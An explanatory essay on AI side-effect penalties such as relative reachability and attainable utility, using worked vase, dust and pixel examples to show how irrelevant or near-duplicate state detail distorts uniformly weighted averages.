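# Trivial and near-duplicate goals in uniformly weighted side-effect penalties

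## How side-effect penalties average over goals

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task did not require. In the usual example, a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer rewarded only a quick arrival, so the robot breaks the vase rather than lose time on a detour. Penalizing broken vases would fix this case, but the room also contains a lamp, a sleeping cat and many other things the designer did not think of.

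Researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty formula that covers damage nobody listed. An influential family of such formulas, dating from 2018, averages over a large set of possible goals. The designer measures how much harder an action makes each goal to achieve and weights all the goals equally in the average.

### The setting

The formulas assume a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect numerical reward. The model has a set of states $S$, each a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, and a set of actions. Each action leads from one state to another, possibly with some randomness, and earns a reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. One action does nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

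The do-nothing action supplies the baseline, the state used for comparison: usually what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Researchers disagree about the moment from which to imagine the agent idle, but that is a separate design choice from the averaging. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

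$$r - \beta \cdot d(\text{current};\ \text{baseline})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that sets how much deviation matters. They explain the role of $\beta$ by setting the vase beside an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but there is no omelette without it. With a suitable $\beta$ the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase, and does not outweigh the large reward for a finished omelette. The formula thus contains no definition of an intended effect. It relies on the task reward being large where the damage is necessary and small where it is not.

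Everything else depends on $d$.

### Reachability and the two vases

Reachability expresses how surely and how soon an agent can get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a start $x$ and a target $y$, Krakovna and colleagues define it as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor for reachability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a target that the agent can certainly reach in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that needs fifty steps has about 0.61. A target the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, time no longer matters, and reachability is the highest probability any policy can achieve of ever reaching the target. The discounted version somewhat penalizes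 damage that the agent could undo. If the robot can glue the vase together in fifty steps, it can still reach the states with an intact vase, but their reachability is lower than before.

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(\text{current};\ \text{baseline}) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(\text{baseline}; s) - R(\text{current}; s),\ 0\big)$$

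For each state $s$, the formula compares how reachable $s$ would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now. The max discards any gain, so only losses add to the penalty. The factor $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, turns the sum into an average that weights every state equally.

The same paper has a small example in an appendix. A room holds two vases, and the agent can break either one, but nobody can mend them. There are four states. The table uses undiscounted reachability to compare the baseline, in which both vases are intact, with the state after the agent has broken vase 1.

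| Target state | Reachable with both intact | Reachable after breaking vase 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, so averaging over the four states gives a penalty of 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is $(1+\gamma)/4$, which approaches 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

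Krakovna and colleagues also compute a penalty of 1/4 for having broken vase 1 when the baseline is a world with vase 2 broken. Two states are reachable from either position, so comparing only the totals would show no difference. Relative reachability compares each state separately, so it penalizes the loss of the state in which only vase 2 is broken, which is reachable from the baseline but not after vase 1 breaks.

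### Reward functions and future tasks

A goal need not be a single state. Someone may want flowers in the vase, or a clean floor, and many different states would serve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, accordingly replace states with reward functions. The attainable utility of a state under a reward function is the most reward an agent could collect from there if that function were its task. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the attainable-utility penalty averages the changes over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of such functions:

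$$d_{AU}(\text{current};\ \text{baseline}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(\text{baseline}) - V_r(\text{current})\big|$$

where $V_r$ is attainable utility under $r$. The version that Turner and colleagues use adds up the changes and divides by the total utility still attainable after doing nothing, which keeps the arbitrary units of the reward functions from affecting the result. It counts gains as well as losses. They wanted an agent that dodges being switched off, and so keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, to pay for that too.

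Each reward function in the set gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Relative reachability is a special case in which the set instead contains one reward function per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. This holds only if the agent cannot collect the reward more than once.

The third variant starts from the reason people mind side effects at all. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, a broken vase would not matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), imagine that once the current task ends the agent will receive another in the same surroundings, as yet unknown. They model the unknown task as a goal state drawn uniformly from all states, so each state $i$ has probability $F(i) = 1/|S|$. When the current task is over, the agent collects an extra reward of

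$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(\text{current})$$

where $V_i$ is the reachability of goal $i$. (At earlier steps it collects a scaled-down amount.) This is a reward for options kept, where relative reachability is a penalty for options lost, but the two come close to being the same thing. In their refined version the agent gets credit for a goal only up to the level that the baseline would have allowed. Suppose the goal lies $n$ steps from the current state and $n'$ steps from the baseline. The credit is then the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, and the loss under relative reachability is $\gamma^{n'}$ minus that same credit. Nothing the agent does can alter $\gamma^{n'}$, so to maximise the credit is to minimise the loss. The equivalence holds where actions have certain outcomes, and Krakovna and colleagues do not claim it for random environments.

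### The weights

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper also supplies a general form that they call a value-difference measure:

$$d_{VD}(\text{current};\ \text{baseline}) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(\text{baseline}) - V_x(\text{current})\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over whatever the designer treats as goals, $V_x$ measures how well the agent can do on goal $x$, $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses, and $w_x$ is the weight of goal $x$. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the same expression to describe the structure these penalties share.

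| Penalty | What $x$ runs over | Weight $w_x$ | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | all states | 1 / number of states | losses |
| Attainable utility | a set of reward functions | 1 / number of functions | losses and gains |
| Future tasks, with baseline | goal states | 1 / number of states | losses |
| Plain reversibility test | all states | 1 for the baseline state, 0 for the rest | losses |

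The last row shows the older approach, which checks only whether the agent can still return to the state used for comparison. It has the same form, with all the weight on one state, so uniform weighting is one of many possible choices of $w_x$.

In the two-vase example, the penalty for the same act in the same room depends heavily on the weights. Breaking vase 1 has a penalty of 1/2 under uniform weights. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the state with both vases intact, and 0 if it is all on the state with both broken, because that state is still reachable.

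### Why designers chose equal weights

With uniform weights, the designer doesn't have to list which side effects matter. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task paper describes the usual approach, in which the designer watches the agent misbehave and repeatedly amends the reward by hand. This is tedious and misses anything the designer neither foresaw nor observed. A uniform average replaces the list of harms with a set of possible goals, which a program can generate from the states themselves. Turner and colleagues take this furthest by using random numbers as goals. In small gridworlds (simulated rooms made of squares), their agents still avoided side effects that nobody had specified.

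Krakovna and colleagues also argue that complicated tasks can often be broken down into simple ones, so a set of single-state goals may represent more of what people want than it seems to. For example, an agent that keeps each of two vases intact also preserves the option of any task that needs both.

Averaging over many goals also fixes a flaw in the plain reversibility test. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, it can't return to the baseline state, so the test gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If the agent's task requires an irreversible act, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the test then gives it no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post that introduced the idea, gives this as the reason for considering every state. A penalty that does so rises with each further irreversible act, because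 more states become unreachable.

The 2018 paper tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never move it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways to a place where it can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the original arrangement, so the reversibility test penalises both routes equally. Agents trained with that test took the short route with every baseline tested, while agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer one.

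The gain in sensitivity is real but smaller than "one vase or a hundred" suggests. If vases break independently and stay broken, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$ relative to a baseline where all are intact. The penalty is 1/2 for one vase, 3/4 for two, and very nearly 1 for a hundred. The tenth vase adds only about a thousandth, so a designer who wants the agent to avoid breaking it has to raise $\beta$ to compensate.

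Equal weights were the choice available without information about how much people value each state, and none of these researchers presents them as final. The 2018 paper ends by noting that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and it suggests giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Later work has continued to use the attainable utility penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, applied it to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, again with a randomly generated goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same penalty but replaces attainable utilities with general scoring functions. However, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), measures of this kind work only in relatively simple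 environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the full state.

### Dust and pixels

In a hand-built gridworld, a state might consist of the positions of the agent and a box, so two states differ only in ways the designer chose. A description of real surroundings could include details as fine as the position of every air molecule. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), pointed out to Krakovna that if reaching a state meant returning every molecule to its old position, no agent could do it. She answered that states would have to be described at a higher level than molecules, in a way that captures the variables important to humans.

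Suppose the room holds one vase and a shelf with ten grains of dust, each of which can lie in either of two spots. A description that mentions only the vase has two states, intact and broken, while one that also records the dust has 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states. The two descriptions differ in granularity, which is how finely they divide the world into states. "Vase intact, seventh grain on the left" and "vase intact, seventh grain on the right" are near-duplicate goals because they differ only in details nobody cares about. The multiplicity of a coarse state is the number of fine-grained states that correspond to it, which is 1,024 for both the intact vase and the broken one.

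Near-duplicate goals are far more numerous when the agent's state is a camera image. Suppose ten pixels show bare wall, each with 256 possible levels of brightness. If those pixels can vary freely, every arrangement of the furniture corresponds to 256¹⁰ images, or about 10²⁴, and a designer who counts each image as a goal has that many goals per arrangement. The future-task agents used random samples of ten goals because the full set is too large to handle in any realistic setting, but a fair sample from a set made up mostly of near-duplicates will also consist mostly of near-duplicates.

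Adding near-duplicate goals increases both the sum of losses and the number that divides it, so whether they do any harm depends on how the average changes. A near-duplicate is a goal that differs from another in something nobody cares about, but a value-free penalty is built with no information about what people care about, so it cannot include that judgement. The two questions are therefore when near-duplicate goals change what a uniformly weighted penalty discourages, and whether a designer can recognise them without first knowing what people value.

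## What near-duplicate goals do to the average

Adding a thousand near-duplicate goals to a uniform average may leave the penalty for breaking a vase unchanged, or may reduce it to almost nothing. The result depends on how the near-duplicates are spread over the outcomes people care about, and on whether the agent can get back to each of them. Both effects follow from the formula for relative reachability. The examples use imaginary rooms, and their numbers are calculated rather than taken from experiments. Reachability is undiscounted unless an example gives a discount factor.

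### Hidden weights

Sort the fine-grained states into groups, so that the states within a group differ only in irrelevant detail. Group $c$ contains $n_c$ states, and there are $N$ states in all. Suppose the agent can reach every state in a group equally well from the baseline, and also equally well from its current position. The group as a whole may be harder to reach from one of these starting points than from the other, and that gives the loss for the group:

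$$L_c = \max\big(R(\text{baseline}; c) - R(\text{current}; c),\ 0\big)$$

The uniform penalty adds up one loss per state and divides by $N$. Group $c$ contributes $n_c$ copies of the same loss, so

$$d_{RR}(\text{current};\ \text{baseline}) = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, L_c$$

A uniform average over fine-grained states is exactly equal to a weighted average over groups of states, where each group's weight is its share of all the states. This is true even if nobody defines the groups. The program that computes the penalty only sums over states, so each outcome's weight depends on how many states the representation happens to contain for it.

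If every group contains the same number of states, the irrelevant detail cancels: with $C$ groups of $n$ states each, $N = nC$, so every group has weight $1/C$ regardless of $n$. In the earlier room with one vase and ten movable grains of dust, breaking the vase puts 1,024 of the 2,048 states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. The penalty is also 1/2 in a description that mentions only the vase, where breaking it puts one of two states out of reach. A large number of trivial goals is therefore harmless in itself, as long as the agent can move every grain back and forth both before and after it breaks the vase.

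Discounting makes the cancellation slightly inexact, because some dust patterns take longer to arrange than others. Suppose moving a grain takes one step and the discount factor is 0.99. Each grain contributes a factor of 1 if it is already in the right spot and 0.99 if it has to be moved. The average reachability of a pattern of ten grains is $0.995^{10}$, or about 0.951, and the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.5 to about 0.476.

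This result arose because the groups were the same size and the agent could reach all the states within a group equally well. Neither condition is safe to assume outside a hand-built example.

### Shards and flickering pixels

Suppose the agent can either permanently lock a vase in an unbreakable case or break the vase into shards. The agent can rearrange the shards freely but can't mend them. There is one state in which the vase is intact and unlocked, one in which it is locked in the case, and $m$ in which it is broken, one for each arrangement of the shards.

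From the baseline, with the vase intact and unlocked, the agent can reach all $m + 2$ states. After breaking the vase it can still reach the $m$ shard arrangements and has lost two states. After locking the vase away it can reach only the state it is in, and has lost $m + 1$. The penalties are

$$\text{breaking: } \frac{2}{m+2} \qquad\qquad \text{sealing: } \frac{m+1}{m+2}$$

If the representation has a single state for "broken", so that $m = 1$, breaking the vase and sealing it both have a penalty of 2/3. If it distinguishes a hundred arrangements of the shards, breaking the vase has a penalty of 2/102, or about 0.02, and sealing it has a penalty of 101/102, or about 0.99. The average counts each arrangement as a separate goal, and sealing the vase puts all of them out of reach. Describing the broken vase in more detail therefore makes the penalty for sealing about fifty times the penalty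 for breaking, even though the vase and the actions are the same.

Changing the scaling factor $\beta$ can't always compensate for near-duplicate goals, because $\beta$ multiplies both penalties by the same number. Suppose the robot earns 10 for sealing a vase for transport in one job, and would gain 1 by breaking a vase in its way in another. The designer wants a single $\beta$ that allows the sealing and prevents the breakage. With $m = 1$, any value between 1.5 and 15 works. With $m = 100$, no value works, because preventing the breakage requires a $\beta$ above 51 and allowing the sealing requires one below about 10.1. For a suitable $\beta$ to exist, the reward for sealing would have to be more than 50 times the gain from breaking the vase.

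The designer could choose a separate $\beta$ for each job, as researchers have done in experiments. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each gridworld and kept the one with the best average score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. That measure reflects the designer's true preferences, including those about side effects, so this tuning already uses some information about what people want. For the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues took the highest value that still let the agent collect the full reward for its task, which requires no such information. Neither procedure can change the ratio between two penalties within one job.

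Sampling goals does not help either. In the shard example, 100 of the 102 goals are arrangements of shards. A designer who draws ten goals at random and keeps that set has about an 82% chance of drawing neither the intact vase nor the sealed one, in which case breaking the vase has no penalty.

Camera images can produce much larger imbalances. Let a vase stand in front of a television that shows static, and let the agent's state be the camera image. Each flickering pixel takes one of 256 brightness levels at random at every step, so every combination turns up sooner or later and has an undiscounted reachability of 1. The rest of the image stays fixed. If $a$ pixels flicker while the vase is intact and $b$ pixels flicker once it is broken, the penalty for breaking it is

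$$\frac{256^a}{256^a + 256^b} = \frac{1}{1 + 256^{\,b-a}}$$

In this room, the penalty for breaking the vase depends almost entirely on where the camera is placed. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the flicker cancels and the penalty is 1/2. If breaking the vase uncovers one more pixel of the screen, the penalty drops to 1/257, or about 0.004, and if it uncovers ten more, the penalty drops to about $10^{-24}$. If the intact vase's glaze reflects the screen on one more pixel than the fragments do, the penalty rises to 256/257.

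### Dust that nobody can put back

In the shard example, the groups differ in size. Dust can also distort the average when the groups are the same size, if the agent can disturb the dust but can't restore it.

The second vase in Krakovna and colleagues' two-vase room could be replaced with a grain of dust that starts on the shelf and can never be found again if the agent's sleeve brushes it off. The room would still have four states with the same transitions between them, so breaking the vase and losing the grain would each have a penalty of 1/2. Relative reachability does not distinguish the two events, because each makes half of the states permanently unreachable.

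Each additional grain affects the penalty as another vase would, so losing two has a penalty of 3/4, and losing $k$ has a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$. With ten grains and one vase there are 2,048 states. Once all ten grains are gone, the agent can reach only two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Breaking the vase then removes one more state, which raises the penalty by 1/2048, or about 0.0005. In a clean room, breaking the vase would raise it by 1/2.

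The hidden-weights identity still holds for groups whose states are all equally reachable, but "vase intact" is no longer such a group. After the grains have gone, only one of its 1,024 states is reachable.

Using a stepwise baseline does not change the penalty here. The 2018 paper recommends this baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened had the agent done nothing on that step. When the agent breaks the vase, the baseline is a room that has already lost its dust. Two states are reachable from that baseline and one is reachable after the vase breaks, so the penalty for the step is again 1/2048.

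The penalty for breaking the vase depends heavily on the order of events, though. An agent that breaks the vase first incurs a penalty of 1/2, and the ten grains it loses afterwards together add slightly less than another 1/2. An agent that has to cross a dusty floor to reach the vase has already incurred nearly all of the possible penalty by the time it gets there, so breaking the vase adds little.

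Suppose the task is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and every route to the goal disturbs ten grains. The unavoidable penalty is $\beta \times 1023/1024$. A designer who chooses the highest $\beta$ that still allows the task can set it no higher than about 1.001. The penalty for breaking the vase is then about 1/2046 of the task's reward, so the agent will break it for any shortcut worth more than that. A larger $\beta$ would protect the vase only by making the agent do nothing. To raise the vase penalty to 1, the designer would need a $\beta$ of 2,048, and the unavoidable penalty for the dust would then be 2,046.

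Krakovna and colleagues tested a milder version of this in Soko-coin, a gridworld adapted from Sokoban in which the agent has to collect coins and boxes stand in the way. A coin disappears when the agent takes it, so the task itself is irreversible. The side effect is pushing a box where it can't be recovered. With two coins and two boxes, an agent with no auxiliary reward caused two side effects per episode, and the future-task agent that computed its auxiliary reward exactly caused none. With three of each, the exact method ran out of memory, and an agent that estimated the reward with a neural network caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward. The method can therefore still reduce side effects when the task requires a few irreversible changes. But taking two coins leaves roughly a quarter of the states reachable, while losing ten grains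 leaves about a thousandth.

### Patterns that never return

A real shelf has far more than ten grains of dust, and air moves them. We can reasonably suppose that an exact arrangement of dust, once gone, never comes back, and that each of the agent's possible actions stirs the air a little differently, leading to different arrangements from then on. Under these assumptions, no state that is reachable after one action is reachable after another.

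The penalty for any action other than doing nothing becomes

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} R(\text{baseline}; s)$$

The formula no longer depends on the current state. Every state that was reachable from the baseline is lost, whether the agent walked around the vase or broke it.

In a small example, the agent can wait, take the detour or walk through the vase on each of ten steps, and each choice leads to its own dust pattern. The possible futures form a branching tree with 88,573 states. Each first action leads to a separate part of the tree with 29,524 states, and the baseline is the part that follows from waiting. An agent that takes the detour or breaks the vase can no longer reach any of the baseline's 29,524 states, so both actions have a penalty of 1/3. In a room without dust, and with reachability undiscounted, the penalty would be 0 for the detour and 1/2 for breaking the vase.

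This is saturation, where each act already has the largest penalty that the baseline allows. The penalties are equal, and adjusting $\beta$ can't make them differ. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent does nothing, which has no penalty. Otherwise it acts as though the vase didn't matter. A stepwise baseline is slightly worse because it penalizes the agent again at each step. A detour takes more steps, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the shorter route through the vase.

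The other versions of the penalty also fail. The refined future-task method gives the agent credit for a goal only if that goal is reachable both from the agent's position and from the baseline. Here no goal is, so the credit is zero for every act. If the designer counts gains as well as losses, the penalty does vary, but in the wrong direction. The losses are fixed, and the gains are all the newly reachable states. An intact vase leaves more states reachable than a broken one, so, other things being equal, preserving the vase produces more gains and a higher penalty.

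Saturation has appeared in experiments with an older, cruder penalty. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and the agent has to reach a goal without taking the dish away. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting arrangement can't be recovered. Krakovna and colleagues report that a penalty for failing to preserve the starting state was always at its maximum of 1 and had the same effect as no penalty. This did no harm, because an agent with no penalty had no reason to interfere with the sushi. Relative reachability avoided saturation in the same gridworld because most other states, such as the agent's positions, remained reachable. The dusty room has no such states, because every full description of the room includes the dust.

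Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments contain a similar all-or-nothing case, which arises because they divide the penalty by total attainable utility. In their gridworlds, the agent can't pursue any of the auxiliary goals after the episode ends, so reaching the goal cell incurs a penalty of exactly 1 after the division. The task reward is 1, so the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing, where the scaling factor $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. Whenever $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished, whichever random goals were drawn.

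### Dust that comes back at random

Suppose instead that the dust returns to its old patterns, but only by chance. At every step a draught reshuffles it into one of $K$ equally likely patterns, and the agent cannot control which. To reach an exact state, the agent must first bring about the part it controls, such as its position, and then wait for the dust to form the right pattern.

The waiting time gives the reachability. On each step the wanted pattern turns up with probability $1/K$, so it first turns up on step $n$ with probability $(1 - 1/K)^{n-1}/K$. Reachability is the average of $\gamma^n$ over these possibilities:

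$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^n \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-1} \frac{1}{K} = \frac{\gamma}{K(1-\gamma) + \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a discount factor used in both of the papers by Krakovna and colleagues, reachability falls off as follows.

| Number of dust patterns $K$ | Reachability of an exact state | Approximate weakening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2 times |
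| 1,000 | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 times |

The right-hand column shows the penalty for breaking the vase. Breaking it still makes half of all states unreachable, so the groups still have equal weights. But for $K = 1{,}000$, nearly all of those states had a reachability of only 0.09 to begin with, so each of them can lose at most 0.09. The penalty drops from 0.5 to about 0.045.

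A larger $\beta$ corrects this. The penalties for irreparable damage and for damage that takes fifty steps to mend both shrink by a factor of eleven, so multiplying $\beta$ by eleven restores both. The range of values that Krakovna and colleagues searched would in many cases have been wide enough to compensate for a factor of eleven. It would not have been wide enough for a factor of ten thousand, but a designer could search larger values.

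If the goals were single states, dividing by total attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues do, would make the correction automatically. In this room, the dust reduces both the reachability that the agent loses and the total it had by the same factor, so the quotient is about 0.503 with either a thousand dust patterns or none. Setting $\gamma = 1$ also removes the problem, because waiting is then not penalized, but an undiscounted penalty no longer discourages damage that the agent could slowly undo.

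Dust that the agent moves by hand can also dilute the penalty if there is enough of it, and the same remedy applies. With a thousand grains that each take one step to move, the average reachability of a pattern is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.007. The penalty for breaking the vase is then about 150 times weaker than in a clean room, even though the agent can put every grain back where it was.

Discounting also reduces one of the earlier distortions. A group of $K$ randomly flickering images contains $K$ goals, each with a reachability of only $\gamma/(K(1-\gamma)+\gamma)$. However large $K$ is, the group's total reachability never exceeds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In the television example, the images of static behind the broken vase now count for at most about 99 times as much as the single image of the intact one, compared with about $10^{24}$ times without discounting.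 A ratio of 99 is still badly wrong, and the limit applies only to detail the agent has to wait for, not to patterns it can make on purpose. For example, thirty grains that the agent can move one step at a time have a total reachability of about 900 million.

### Random rewards

So far each goal has been a single state. The attainable-utility penalty instead uses random reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state. In the shard example, this makes the imbalance from near-duplicates worse, even though no reward function is devoted to a single arrangement of shards.

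Suppose each fine-grained state has an independent random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient and can stay in any state it reaches. Its attainable utility per step is then the reward of the best state it can reach. The expected value of the best of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the first two values, 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two, to measure how much control over the future a position gives an agent.

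From the baseline the agent can choose among $m + 2$ states, after breaking the vase among $m$, and after sealing it the agent has only one. Averaged over all random reward functions, the penalties are

$$\text{breaking: } \frac{m+2}{m+3} - \frac{m}{m+1} = \frac{2}{(m+1)(m+3)}$$

$$\text{sealing: } \frac{m+2}{m+3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{m+1}{2(m+3)}$$

With $m = 1$, both penalties are 1/4. With $m = 100$, the penalty is about 0.0002 for breaking the vase and about 0.49 for sealing it. The ratio between them is roughly 2,550, compared with about 50 for single-state goals. Before rounding, the larger ratio is exactly the square of the smaller one.

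Large groups do well here because they have more chances of a high reward. Each of the 102 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so for 100 out of every 102 reward functions the best state is some arrangement of shards. An agent with one of those reward functions loses nothing when the vase breaks. An agent with one of the other two loses only a little, because the best of the hundred shard arrangements is almost certain to have a reward close to 1 as well. The square comes from multiplying the small chance of a loss by the small size of that loss.

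The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describe the same tendency from the agent's side. When an agent maximizes average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to head for the larger of two sets of final states, provided the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. To define "most", Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and count each shuffled version once, though a footnote adds that some versions may be likelier than others in practice. They also remark that optimal policies would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options. The shard example is consistent with this, since the penalty for breaking is above zero for every $m$. But the theorems establish only the direction of the tendency, which is very small at $m = 100$.

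Random rewards also undo the cancellation between groups of equal size. In a room that has only an intact and a broken state, breaking the vase reduces the expected best reward from 2/3 to 1/2, for a penalty of 1/6. Adding the ten movable grains gives each of the two groups 1,024 states. Breaking the vase then reduces the agent's choice from 2,048 states to 1,024, for a penalty of only about 0.0005. An accident that left the agent permanently stuck in a single state would still have a penalty of about 0.5, roughly a thousand times as much. Without the grains, breaking the vase and getting stuck would have had the same penalty. With fine-grained states, an average over random rewards therefore still heavily penalizes a drastic loss of options but barely penalizes the loss of a vase.

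Dividing by total attainable utility does not correct these ratios, because both acts start from the same situation and so have the same divisor.

The extent of this effect is harder to predict in trained agents, because they have to estimate attainable utility from experience. Turner and colleagues met this difficulty when they moved from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions. They judged that an agent would need an extreme amount of experience to learn the value of uniformly random rewards over raw observations. Their main method instead took its reward from a neural network that compressed each observation to a single number. They also tried a random projection, which computes a reward from a reduced version of the image using random weights. On the one task where cells kept appearing at random, agents with the compressed reward caused 39% of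 the side effects of an agent with no penalty, and agents with the random projection caused 52%. On the other tasks, the projection gave little or no improvement. Neither method gives each image an independent reward, so the results do not show how a uniform average over raw images would behave.

### What a different scaling factor can repair

Because $\beta$ multiplies every penalty by the same number, raising it can make up for weakened penalties only when the penalties for all kinds of damage have shrunk by the same proportion. The table compares penalties with and without the irrelevant detail.

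| Case | Without the detail | With the detail | Can retuning $\beta$ repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups (100 shard arrangements) | breaking 0.67, sealing 0.67 | breaking 0.02, sealing 0.99 | No, the ratio has changed |
| Irreversible dust (ten grains already lost) | breaking 0.5 | breaking 0.0005 | No, the penalty for dust rises too |
| Saturation (patterns never recur) | breaking 0.5, detour 0 | breaking 0.33, detour 0.33 | No, the penalties are equal |
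| Dilution (1,000 random patterns, $\gamma = 0.99$) | breaking 0.5 | breaking 0.045 | Yes, with a $\beta$ about 11 times larger |
| Random rewards (100 shard arrangements) | breaking 0.25, sealing 0.25 | breaking 0.0002, sealing 0.49 | No, the ratio has changed |

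## The view that irrelevant detail defeats a value-free penalty

Some researchers doubt that a side-effect penalty can be useful without information about what people value. Krakovna, who proposed relative reachability, said in her 2021 AXRP interview that a penalty both value-free and useful is "probably not possible".

Her main concern is that a value-free penalty would mostly respond to irrelevant detail, because two states of a real room differ mostly in heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. She thinks random reward functions don't help, because most of them would mainly reward particular configurations of air molecules.

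Suppose the room has one vase and ten movable grains of dust, and each of its 2,048 states has an independent random reward. On average, the vase's condition then accounts for one part in 2,047 of the variation in reward between states, and the dust accounts for the rest. With thirty grains, the vase's share drops to about one part in two billion.

Irrelevant detail can cancel out of the average, so the penalty need not fail. But the cancellation breaks down under random rewards, and no agent can put air molecules back where they were. Krakovna's claim is a prediction that the conditions for cancellation will not hold in real surroundings.

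### Values in the description of states

An average over states depends on which states the designer lists. A designer who includes vases and leaves out molecules has judged that vases matter and molecules don't. The formula looks neutral only because the designer made this judgement before applying it. By the hidden-weights identity, choosing a description also means choosing the weights.

A designer who makes the description coarser still has to judge where to stop, because in the coarsest possible description the whole world is always in the same state and every action has a penalty of zero. Krakovna's rule in the AXRP interview is to make the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that affects how much people value an outcome. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description needs separate states for green and red vases. Applying this rule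 therefore requires some knowledge of people's preferences.

Krakovna also recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on side effects, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket held ordinary water, probably nobody minds, but if it held some special kind of water, the spill matters. The agent's movements and the splash are the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know what people want from the water. Krakovna was unsure how much she liked this example, and it is weaker than the argument about molecules. Special water presumably differs physically from pool water, and a sufficiently detailed description would include that difference, but it would also include a great many differences that nobody cares about.

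### Irrelevant factors, butterfly effects and chaos

Critics often group irrelevant detail with two other problems, butterfly effects and chaos. All three come from the complexity of the physical world, but they need different remedies.

A butterfly effect is a large, unpredictable consequence of a small action. A computer that does useful work gives off heat, which moves the surrounding air and eventually alters the weather. People then do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. It matters a great deal who is born, so these consequences are not irrelevant detail. Even a designer who removed every molecule from the description would still have to decide whether to penalize the agent for these consequences.

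If the penalty covers butterfly effects, every action gets an enormous penalty, even those that people regard as harmless. If it exempts them, an agent that predicts much better than people do could deliberately use them to cause harm. In the AXRP interview, Filan compared a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later with an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Both change the world's weather, and he asked how a penalty could distinguish them without referring to what people care about.

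People seem to hold one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Someone hit by a car after walking into a busy street bears some responsibility, but someone hit by a brick falling from a building does not. A designer could imitate this by limiting how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions, but that would also make the agent less useful. Krakovna suggested in the interview that it might help to reward the agent for behaving in ways people can understand. An agent rewarded this way would have less incentive to influence Charlie's vote by giving him apricots for breakfast when he wants biscuits. She did not know whether this would work.

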